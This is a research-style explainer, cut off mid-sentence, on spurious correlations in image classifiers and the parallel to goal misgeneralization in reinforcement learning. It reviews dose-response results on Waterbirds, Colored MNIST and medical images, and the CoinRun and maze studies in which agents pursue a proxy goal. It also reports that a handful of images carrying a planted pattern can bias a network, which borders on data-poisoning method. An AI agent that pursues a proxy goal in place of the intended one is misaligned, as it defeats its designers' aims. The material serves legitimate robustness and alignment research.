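# How the share of counterexamples in training data controls shortcut learning, and what this says about the goals of reinforcement-learning agents

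## What are spurious correlations, minority groups and ambiguous goals?

A spurious correlation is an association between a property of the input and the right answer that holds in most of the training data, even though the property does not determine the answer. A model trained on such data can learn to rely on the property, and it then makes errors where the association fails. Most research on the problem concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of several categories. A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The rewards in training may fit two goals about equally well, and the agent may pursue the one its designers did not intend.

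The standard example of a spurious correlation comes from a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. A neural network trained on these images in the usual way does well on average but much worse on birds in front of the wrong background, because it has partly learned to classify the background.

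The standard example of the second problem comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

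In both cases, a simple rule ("water means waterbird" or "run to the right") scored almost as well in training as the intended rule. About one in twenty of the bird photographs were exceptions to the simple rule, but none of the CoinRun levels were, so the training reward in CoinRun could not distinguish the two goals.

### Core features, spurious features and groups

The core feature is the property of the input that determines the right answer, here the bird. The background is a spurious feature, which matches the answer in most training examples but doesn't determine it. A model that bases its decisions on a spurious feature uses a shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that a spurious feature in the data does harm only when a model relies on it.

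Which feature counts as spurious depends on the task. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reversed the Waterbirds task by training networks to name the background, and the networks relied on the bird. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, but if only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the signature would predict the label purely because of how someone collected the pictures.

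Definitions of a spurious correlation differ. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require a spurious attribute to occur with more than one label, which excludes a background that matches the bird in every image. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects this requirement, arguing that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. The wider definition seems preferable, because under the narrower one a case like CoinRun, where the misleading cue predicted the goal perfectly throughout training, would have no counterpart among classifiers.

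Each example has a label *y* and a spurious feature with value *a*. Each pair *g* = (*y*, *a*) defines a group, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A counterexample is a training example whose spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as a waterbird in front of a forest. The minority groups are those made up of counterexamples. The minority fraction, *m*, is the share of counterexamples in the training set.

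Papers report this share in several ways. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use the "majority fraction", which is 1 − *m*. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a spurious correlation of 95%, which is also 1 − *m*. That figure is a share of examples, not a correlation coefficient, although in a simple case one can be calculated from the other.

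Suppose that *y* and *a* each take the values +1 and −1, and each value occurs half the time. Both variables then have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation coefficient equals the average of the product *ya*. The product is +1 when the spurious feature agrees with the label, which happens with probability 1 − *m*, and −1 when it disagrees, which happens with probability *m*. Hence

corr(*y*, *a*) = (1 − *m*) − *m* = 1 − 2*m*.

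A minority fraction of 5% gives a coefficient of 0.90, and 50% gives zero, meaning that the background carries no information about the bird. Cutting *m* from 5% to 1% removes four out of five counterexamples from the training set but raises the coefficient only from 0.90 to 0.98.

### Ordinary training and two kinds of accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It searches for the model *f* with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples,

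(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction for input *x*ᵢ is. Every example has equal weight and the group plays no part in the formula. Counterexamples therefore influence the result only in proportion to their number, unless the model gets them badly wrong and their individual losses grow large.

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that a model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any single group. The two can differ greatly. A classifier that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever it detected water would have an average accuracy of 95% on the Waterbirds training images, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would mislabel every counterexample.

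The average accuracy depends on how common each group is at test time. In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. The imaginary classifier would be right on only half of those images. To report an average that matches the training conditions, they weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which brings the figure back to about 95%.

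### The benchmarks

Two image datasets carry much of the evidence on classifiers. The counts below are for their training sets.

| Dataset | Group | Images | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
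| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 240 are counterexamples, so *m* is 5.0%. The formula 1 − 2*m* is only approximate here because it assumes balanced classes, and landbirds make up 77% of the images. The counts give a correlation coefficient of about 0.87. The birds come from a collection with species labels. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds show oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest.

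The names of the Waterbirds groups differ between papers, so they need checking. Kirichenko and colleagues list the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) make the same swap in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. The 56 images are actually waterbirds on land, the smallest group, according to Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset. The swap doesn't change the minority fraction, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know which birds a model misclassifies most often. Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, which Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, though they still use the standard version. Even a few errors could matter in a group of 56 images.

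CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to decide whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men are the rare group, at just under 1% of 162,770 images. Unlike in Waterbirds, the correlation is lopsided. Only 2% of the men are blond, so "man" is an excellent predictor of "not blond", but 24% of the women are blond, so "woman" is a poor predictor of "blond". Counting every non-blond woman as a counterexample would put *m* at 45% and the correlation coefficient at about 0.31, which would make the dataset look almost harmless. The share of men among the blond people, 5.7%, is more informative. CelebA therefore has no single minority fraction comparable to that of Waterbirds, and the 1% figure describes only the blond men.

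The term "minority group" is hard to apply to this dataset. Hill and colleagues describe minority groups as the smallest group in each class. By that rule, the 66,874 non-blond men would be a minority group, even though they fit the usual correlation.

Hill and colleagues use both image datasets alongside two text benchmarks, so the field's test datasets have changed little since 2019. In MultiNLI, the model is given a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never" in the second sentence, which accompany contradictions more often than other labels. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity.

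Another benchmark, Colored MNIST, exists in two forms that are easy to confuse. Both add colour as a spurious feature to MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced the original in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped the label at random in 25% of the images. They coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, but reversed the colour in 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test set.

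Because of the label noise, shape predicts the training label in 75% of cases, while colour predicts it in 80% or 90%. Ordinary training therefore rewards a model for following colour when the two disagree, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Shape would become the better predictor only if the share of colour exceptions rose above 25%.

Later versions leave the labels clean. Kirichenko and colleagues use one with five classes, each made up of two digits and assigned its own colour. They gave a share of the training images one of the other four colours at random, and varied that share from 20% down to 0.5% and to none. Shape determines the label in every image, so a model could reach perfect accuracy without using colour, and any reliance on colour reflects how the network learns. This version isolates the effect of the minority fraction much better than the original, where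 the outcome also depends on which feature predicts better. If the five colours were assigned at random, four images in five would be mismatches, so the correlation vanishes at *m* = 80%, compared with 50% in a two-class task.

### Intended goals, proxy goals and distinguishing levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards usually counting for less. The intended goal is the one the designers want the agent to learn, such as "reach the coin". A proxy goal is a different goal that earns the agent nearly the same reward in training, such as "reach the right-hand end".

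Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to pursue a different goal. An agent that falls into the first pit has instead failed in capability. The researchers infer the proxy goal from behaviour, and more than one may fit. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall beside the coin or simply moving right, and it took further experiments to favour the second explanation.

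*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) classifies levels, the individual environments in which an agent can train, by whether training in them can correct such an error. In one of the paper's games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. The level is then non-distinguishing, and training in it gives no signal against the proxy. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that runs to the corner usually misses it.

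Their formal criterion uses regret, the shortfall between the return a policy earns in a level and the best return possible there. For a policy π in a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ),

where *V* is the expected return under the intended goal. A level is distinguishing, for a chosen threshold *C*, if some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly has a regret greater than *C* there. The definition asks only for some such policy because there may be several equally good routes to the corner, and one of them may happen to cross the cheese.

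Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw each training level from a distinguishing generator with probability α and from a non-distinguishing one otherwise, so α is the share of distinguishing levels in training. They then evaluate the agent on distinguishing levels. A disambiguating episode is one that the agent plays in a distinguishing level. The original CoinRun experiment corresponds to α = 0, where the goal is ambiguous in the strict sense. When α is small but positive, the training reward weakly favours the intended goal.

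### The proposed parallel

Langosco and colleagues have already compared goal misgeneralization with classifiers that use unreliable features, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues have likened it to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is a reward function. We can make the comparison more specific by matching the quantities that experimenters vary and measure in each problem.

| Classification | Reinforcement learning |
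|---|---|
| Counterexample | Distinguishing level |
| Minority fraction *m* | Share α of distinguishing levels |
| Worst-group accuracy | Return on distinguishing levels |

Simple arithmetic supports the match. A classifier that relies wholly on the spurious feature gets a share *m* of the training examples wrong. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level earns an average return at most α below the best possible. When *m* or α is small, the corresponding classifier or agent scores close to the best possible in training, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum could produce it.

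This shows only that the two failures are possible for similar reasons. Experiments have to test the hypothesis that they also respond similarly to the share of exceptions. If the hypothesis is right, return on distinguishing levels should rise with α roughly as worst-group accuracy rises with *m*, and remedies that help classifiers at a fixed *m* should have counterparts that help agents at a fixed α.

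The parallel between classifiers and agents is open to doubt even at the level of definitions. A classifier that relies only on the background scores zero in the minority groups because it gets every counterexample wrong, but an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes reach it by accident. Langosco and colleagues had to estimate how often this happens before they could interpret their results. Low return is also harder to interpret than low accuracy on birds with the wrong background, since an agent may fail in an unfamiliar level through lack of skill. A test of the parallel therefore has to check that the agent remains skilful, for instance by measuring how reliably it reaches the proxy goal in the same levels.

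The comparison also assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, just as work on spurious correlations assumes that counterexamples are labeled correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that in practice a reward function may be wrong in exactly these unusual situations. If it is, raising α would reinforce the wrong behavior.

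## How does image classifiers' accuracy fall as counterexamples become rarer?

The standard Waterbirds training set, in which 5% of images are counterexamples, gives only one point on a dose-response curve, which shows how reliance on a spurious feature changes with the share of counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues measured two more points. They made a balanced training set by replacing the backgrounds of as few images as needed to remove the correlation between bird and background, and a set without counterexamples by discarding both minority groups. On each set they trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The network had already been trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large general collection of labeled images, a step called pretraining.

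Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% with balanced data, 73.8% at the usual correlation strength of 95%, and 38.4% at 100%. When the researchers inverted the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the spurious feature, the accuracies were 93.2%, 77.4% and 36.1%. The curve was nearly the same whichever feature was spurious, although other researchers have suggested that networks are especially prone to learning backgrounds.

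Most of the drop in accuracy comes after counterexamples are already rare. In the original task, reducing the minority fraction from 50% to 5% lowered worst-group accuracy by 18 points, or 0.4 points for each percentage point of counterexamples. Reducing it from 5% to zero lowered accuracy by another 35 points, or about 7 for each percentage point. These three fractions are too few to show where the decline steepens.

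Kirichenko and colleagues do not state how many training runs they averaged for these figures. In their separate experiment with five networks per condition, the final drop was far larger than the variation between runs. Removing the minority examples from Waterbirds lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 31.9%, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 3.6 points. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training data, fell only from 98.1% to 96.0%.

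The same experiment included CelebA, where only blond men were counted as a minority group. Without minority examples, worst-group accuracy fell from 46.9% to 21.7%, again over five runs, while average accuracy went from 95.3% to 95.2%. The comparison has only two points, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes between them.

Worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on birds against plain grey, so it could not learn to associate water with waterbirds. It scored 75.2% on the ordinary test images, hardly better than the network trained at 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently confuse a network even without that association. The network trained at 100% correlation reached 94% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with grey. It could recognize the birds, and its errors arose when the background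 conflicted with the bird.

### Colored MNIST and Dominoes

The five-class version of Colored MNIST gives a more detailed curve, with six minority fractions and three runs at each. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on it from random weights for 5 epochs. The table shows the results alongside those for Waterbirds. With five colours, the correlation disappears at a minority fraction of 80%, so the first row uses a different fraction for each dataset.

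| Correlation strength | Minority fraction | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, inverted task | Colored MNIST (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correlation | 50% or 80% | 91.9% | 93.2% | 94.5% ± 1.0 |
| 80% | 20% | – | – | 85.1% ± 2.2 |
| 90% | 10% | – | – | 66.0% ± 7.2 |
| 95% | 5% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 40.8% ± 3.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | – | – | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 38.4% | 36.1% | 0.0% ± 0.0 |

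Reducing the minority fraction from 80% to 20% lowered worst-group accuracy by only 9 percentage points. Halving it to 10% lowered accuracy by another 19 points, and halving it again to 5% lowered it by 25. Accuracy reached zero somewhere between 5% and 0.5%, so the roughly 270 counterexamples that remained at 0.5%, the lowest nonzero fraction, made no measurable difference to the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy covers only the worst of the 25 groups formed by five classes and five colours, so a network can score zero and still classify some counterexamples correctly. This makes it a harsher measure here than on Waterbirds, which has four groups.

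Kirichenko and colleagues also used a set of images called Dominoes, each made of two pictures stacked vertically. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The label depends on the bottom half, which shows a 7 or a 9 in the easiest version, a coat or a dress in another, and a photograph of a car or a truck in the hardest. The researchers trained a ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from random weights for 500 epochs at correlation strengths of 95%, 99% and 100%.

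At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was zero on all three versions because the network relied entirely on the digit at the top. At 99% and 95%, it learned the bottom half well, and it did even better when the researchers blacked out the top half of the test images. They present these results as a chart and do not state the number of runs. Accuracy on Dominoes therefore rises steeply between 0% and 1% counterexamples, while on Colored MNIST the corresponding rise begins only above 0.5%.

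### No counterexamples and a few counterexamples

Without counterexamples, a rule based on the spurious feature can fit the training data as well as one based on the core feature, so the training loss does not favor the core feature. Which feature the network uses then depends on factors such as how easy each one is to learn and what the network has learned before. In Dominoes, telling 0 from 1 is much easier than telling cars from trucks, and it is enough to get every training label right.

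CelebA differs because a network still has to use hair color to classify the women, even after the blond men are removed from the training data. This probably helps explain why the network classified some blond men correctly without having trained on any. On Waterbirds, the background was a perfect predictor in the 100% condition. The remaining accuracy most likely came from pretraining, since the network had already learned to recognize many kinds of objects from ImageNet.

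In principle, a single counterexample is enough to favour the intended feature over the shortcut, because the shortcut no longer fits all of the training data. But the penalty for using the shortcut can still be very small. On Colored MNIST at 99.5% correlation, a network that used only colour would classify 99.5% of the training images correctly. To get the remaining 0.5% right, it would have to learn the shapes of the digits or memorize those images individually.

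The contrast with Dominoes suggests that training length matters when counterexamples are this rare. The Dominoes network went through its data 500 times, and the Colored MNIST network 5 times. But the experiments also used different networks and numbers of classes, and the Dominoes data had twice the share of counterexamples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of longer training.

### Why 240 counterexamples can outperform 2,700

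Kirichenko and colleagues trained on 54,000 MNIST images after setting aside a tenth of the set for validation. At a correlation strength of 95%, about 2,700 of the training images were counterexamples, compared with 240 in the standard Waterbirds set. Counterexamples made up 5% of the training data in both cases, but worst-group accuracy was 40.8% on Colored MNIST and 73.8% on Waterbirds.

| | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST |
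|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4,795 | 54,000 |
| Counterexamples | 240 | About 2,700 |
| Minority groups | 2 | 20 |
| Counterexamples per group | 184 and 56 | About 135 |
| Starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet | Random |
| Epochs | 50 | 5 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 73.8% | 40.8% |

The advantage in the number of counterexamples shrinks once we count how often the network trained on each image. Multiplying the counterexamples by the epochs gives 12,000 presentations on Waterbirds and 13,500 on Colored MNIST. But those on Colored MNIST were spread over ten times as many groups, so each group had about 675 presentations, compared with 2,800 for the smallest group on Waterbirds.

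The same correlation strength also means something different when there are more classes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, give a formula for how much information a spurious feature *T* carries about the label *Y*. If there are *K* equally common classes, the feature matches the label with probability *p*, and mismatches are spread evenly, the information in bits is

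*I*(*Y*; *T*) = log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ [(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)].

At a correlation strength of *p* = 0.95, the feature supplies about 71% of the information needed to determine the label in a two-class task and about 83% in a five-class task. A two-class task would need a correlation strength of about 97.5% to reach 83%. Colour is therefore a somewhat more powerful shortcut than the nominal 95% suggests, although the comparison is approximate because Waterbirds has unequal classes.

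Pretraining probably matters more, at least on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with pretraining and 6.9% from random weights. Even pretrained networks trained on no counterexamples reached 31.9%. Without pretraining, average accuracy also fell from 98.1% to 88.0%, so the network was less accurate overall as well as more biased. The researchers attribute the difference to dataset size, since 4,800 images are too few to learn good visual features from scratch. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, starting from random weights lowered worst-group accuracy only from 46.9% to 39.8%.

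Pretraining might not raise the Colored MNIST network's accuracy much. Digits are easy to learn, and the same small network reached 94.5% without pretraining when colour was random. An experiment would have to change the starting weights, the number of epochs and the number of groups one at a time to show which of them accounts for the gap.

Training settings can also matter a great deal when the minority fraction is fixed. Kirichenko and colleagues varied weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, on standard Waterbirds, with and without random cropping and flipping of the training images. All the networks in the table were pretrained.

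| Weight decay | Random crops and flips | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | Yes | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| 0.001 | No | 73.4% | 97.7% |
| 0.01 | No | 66.4% | 97.1% |
| 0.01 | Yes | 24.1% | 94.4% |

The drop from 74.9% to 24.1% is larger than the drop from removing every counterexample. Retraining only the last layer of the weaker network still raised its accuracy to 88%. Changing the learning rate or batch size had much less effect, with accuracy between 69.5% and 76.5%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed between 40.6% and 46.9% in all the settings tried.

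Weight decay alone probably did not cause the drop on Waterbirds. The network that scored 73.8% in the three-point curve also had a weight decay of 0.01, with random crops and flips and the same learning rate and batch size. The clearest difference in the listed settings is that it trained for 50 epochs, while networks in the later experiments usually trained for 100. The 24.1% figure also has no standard deviation, so it may describe a single unlucky run. Even so, worst-group accuracy measured at one minority fraction may depend as much on the training recipe as on the data.

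### Finer sweeps and newer models

Results on medical images show a similar bend. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on three versions of each of four datasets, with a possible shortcut in 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive examples. One such shortcut was a pacemaker in an X-ray of an enlarged heart. They tested the networks on balanced data and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

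| Task | Shortcut | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Age (CelebA) | Smile | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

AUC changed by no more than 0.03 in any row between 50% and 75%, then fell by between 0.08 and 0.19. On test data with the same perfect correlation as the training data, AUC was 0.98 for all four tasks. Weng and colleagues do not give the number of runs, so the small differences between the first two columns may be noise.

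Park and colleagues ran longer sweeps with five levels, using two ten-class image sets, one of handwritten digits and the other from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They laid a texture over the images as the spurious feature. In most of the experiments, they kept a network's features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. The networks included newer models such as DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They also trained two entire networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on test images whose texture indicated the wrong class.

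| Texture matches label | Minority fraction | Digits, fixed features | CIFAR-10, fixed features | CIFAR-10, full training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% (chance) | 90% | 58.9% | 56.9% | 30.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 56.8% | 55.2% | 24.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.5% | 50.8% | 15.4% |
| 75% | 25% | 38.3% | 44.9% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 0.0% |

The digit figures average ten kinds of features over five runs, and the fixed-feature CIFAR-10 figures average seven kinds over three runs. Both include raw pixels as well as pretrained networks, so they do not describe only the newest models. With fixed features on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 12 points as the match rate rose from 10% to 75%, then by another 34 points as it rose to 100%. There are no measurements between 75% and 100%, where the results on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST suggest most of the change would occur.

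Full training gave a different curve, with accuracy falling to half its starting value by the time the match rate reached 50%. A 50% match rate is already a strong correlation in a ten-class task, because the texture points to the right class half of the time and to any particular wrong class only about 6% of the time. The flat part of the curve can therefore be short or absent when a network has to learn its features from the biased data, so we can't assume in general that accuracy will hold up as counterexamples become rarer.

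Counterexamples early in training also gave little lasting protection. Park and colleagues continued training the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks on images whose texture strongly predicted the label. After one epoch, accuracy on conflicting images had fallen from 30.5% to 4.7% for the networks first trained on images whose texture was uncorrelated with the label. After 48 epochs, it was zero for every network, whatever the minority fraction in its earlier training data.

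In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, each on data with a different level of spurious correlation. The spurious feature was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. To measure reliance on it, they generated a version of each X-ray as it would look from the other direction and checked whether the diagnosis changed. It changed for 11% of images when the training data had no spurious correlation and for 47% when the correlation was strongest. The rate rose almost consistently with the level of correlation in the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two.

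The growing reliance on the shortcut was not visible in AUC on the real images, which stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten classifiers. The artificial images are also an imperfect test. In another experiment, a separate classifier found the original fluid status in only 73% of cases after the generator changed the view, so some of the changed diagnoses, probably including many of the 11%, may reflect unintended changes to the lungs.

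*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) also distinguishes mathematically between using a shortcut and failing because of it. In its simple two-class model, the shortcut's average strength in training determines when the classifier switches to it. Whether the classifier then fails depends separately on the shortcut's strength in the test data.

The evidence on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, is less direct. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples that involved spurious correlations, on randomly chosen ordinary examples, and on a mixture of the two, using five random splits of the data. The study did not vary the share of counterexamples to a single shortcut, so it gives no curve to compare with the one for Waterbirds.

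### Spurious patterns in only a few images

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, varied how often a spurious feature appeared in training. They took the dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10 and put a coloured square in the corner of some of the dog images. They trained a small network from scratch at each of 17 levels, ranging from 0% to 100% of dogs with the square. No ship or automobile had the square in training, so it was a perfectly reliable sign of a dog even when it was rare.

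At test time, the network still recognized dogs without the square until nearly all of the training dogs had it. But it began classifying ships with the square as dogs when a much smaller share of the training dogs had it. This is because the network could learn from dogs without the square that a dog need not have one, but no training image showed a ship with the square. Adding more dogs without the square would make the square rarer but would not supply that counterexample. Bacha and George plot these results but do not state how many runs they made, so the exact position of each drop is uncertain.

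Very few examples can be enough to teach a network a spurious pattern. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added small shapes or patches of random noise to between 1 and 5,000 training images of one class. They used three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images and trained five networks per condition. Their "spurious score" is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of that class by more than a threshold (10 percentage points for ten classes).

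For the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three training examples than with none, on all three datasets and for both classes the researchers tried. Accuracy on unmodified test images hardly changed. When the researchers added the pattern to test images from other classes, accuracy began to drop further somewhere between 10 and 100 training examples. A few examples could therefore shift the network's probabilities without causing many more errors.

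The effect also occurred with natural features. In NICO++, a collection of photographs labeled by object and setting, Yang and colleagues removed all photographs with one setting, such as autumn, from the training data, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly increased how often a pretrained ResNet-50 mistook other objects in that setting for the object in the added photographs.

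These results are consistent with the failure of 270 counterexamples on Colored MNIST. The rare pattern always accompanied the same class, so a network could use it without making any training errors. The counterexamples on Colored MNIST were outnumbered by nearly 54,000 images in which colour gave the right answer. The outcomes measured were also different, and a change of 10 points in a predicted probability is much easier to produce than a correct classification. In a simplified linear model, Yang and colleagues found a sharp change as soon as the share of images with the pattern rose above zero, if the pattern was strong compared with the background noise.

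They could reduce the effect with weight decay, but not eliminate it. They think weight decay works by suppressing features that appear in only a few training examples. This might also help explain the poor Waterbirds result with strong weight decay, because what a network must learn to classify the counterexamples correctly affects only 5% of the images there. If so, strong weight decay would protect a network against rare spurious patterns but also make it less responsive to rare counterexamples.

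## Why does a network keep the shortcut when its training data contradict it?

A large network can classify every training example correctly, including the counterexamples, and still rely on the shortcut. Early in training on Waterbirds, it learns that water usually means waterbird, which gives the right answer for 95% of the images. The other 5% still produce a large loss. The network could reduce that loss either by learning what waterbirds look like or by memorizing those images from details no other image shares, such as an oddly shaped branch. Once it has memorized them, its training loss is close to zero and it has little left to learn from. It will then misclassify a new waterbird in a forest, because the memorized branch is missing.

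Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested this explanation by comparing a classifier that could memorize individual examples with one that could not. They trained both on artificial data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and was scaled up so that a model would learn it faster than the core feature. In one version of the data, each example also had its own random noise, which a classifier could memorize. Both classifiers learned the spurious feature first. The classifier trained without noise then shifted to the core feature and handled new counterexamples well. The one trained with noise reached zero training loss by fitting the noise in individual counterexamples, and it continued to misclassify new ones.

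### Model size and the amount to memorize

If memorization is the cause, models that can memorize more should do worse on the minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper on overparameterization, which means making a model larger than necessary to reach zero training error. On CelebA, they trained a ResNet-10 at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, converted its output into 1 to 10,000 random features, and trained a linear classifier on those. They reweighted training so that every group counted equally, however few examples it had.

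| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Many random features | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so anyone looking only at the average would have chosen the largest ones.

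With ordinary training, model size made little difference. Worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every size. This is probably because a small model can get the counterexamples wrong without raising its average loss much. Reweighting makes those errors add more to the loss. A small model then has to use the core feature, but a large model can still avoid the errors by memorizing the counterexamples.

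To find out which properties of the data matter, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 training points, each with 100 core and 100 spurious dimensions. For label *y* and spurious attribute *a*, both either +1 or −1, the inputs were

*x*_core ~ N(*y***1**, σ²_core *I*) and *x*_spu ~ N(*a***1**, σ²_spu *I*).

Each core coordinate is *y* plus random noise, and each spurious coordinate is *a* plus random noise. The spurious-core information ratio is the ratio of their noise variances, σ²_core/σ²_spu, so it is high when the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. By default, the researchers set σ²_core to 100 and σ²_spu to 1, for a ratio of 100, and made 90% of the points majority examples.

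We can estimate how many training points a model would have to memorize if it used only one of the features. The average of the 100 core coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 around *y*, so its sign is wrong for about 16% of the points, or 476 of the 3,000. We can almost always determine *a* from the average of the spurious coordinates, but *a* disagrees with the label for the 300 counterexamples. A model that uses the shortcut therefore has fewer points to memorize. This is only a rough guide, since a model can combine the two features.

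A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of the largest models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, a large model did best. Large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when both the majority share and the information ratio were high. With groups of equal size, large models outperformed all the small ones. With a majority share of 0.9, small models did better only when the ratio was at least about 1.

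### Comparing the norms

Sagawa and colleagues also analyzed a linear classifier with one core input, one spurious input and *N* noise inputs. To separate the training data, its weights *w* must satisfy *y*ᵢ(*w* · *x*ᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example *i*. When *N* is large, many sets of weights do so. Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss moves toward the direction of the set with the smallest norm,

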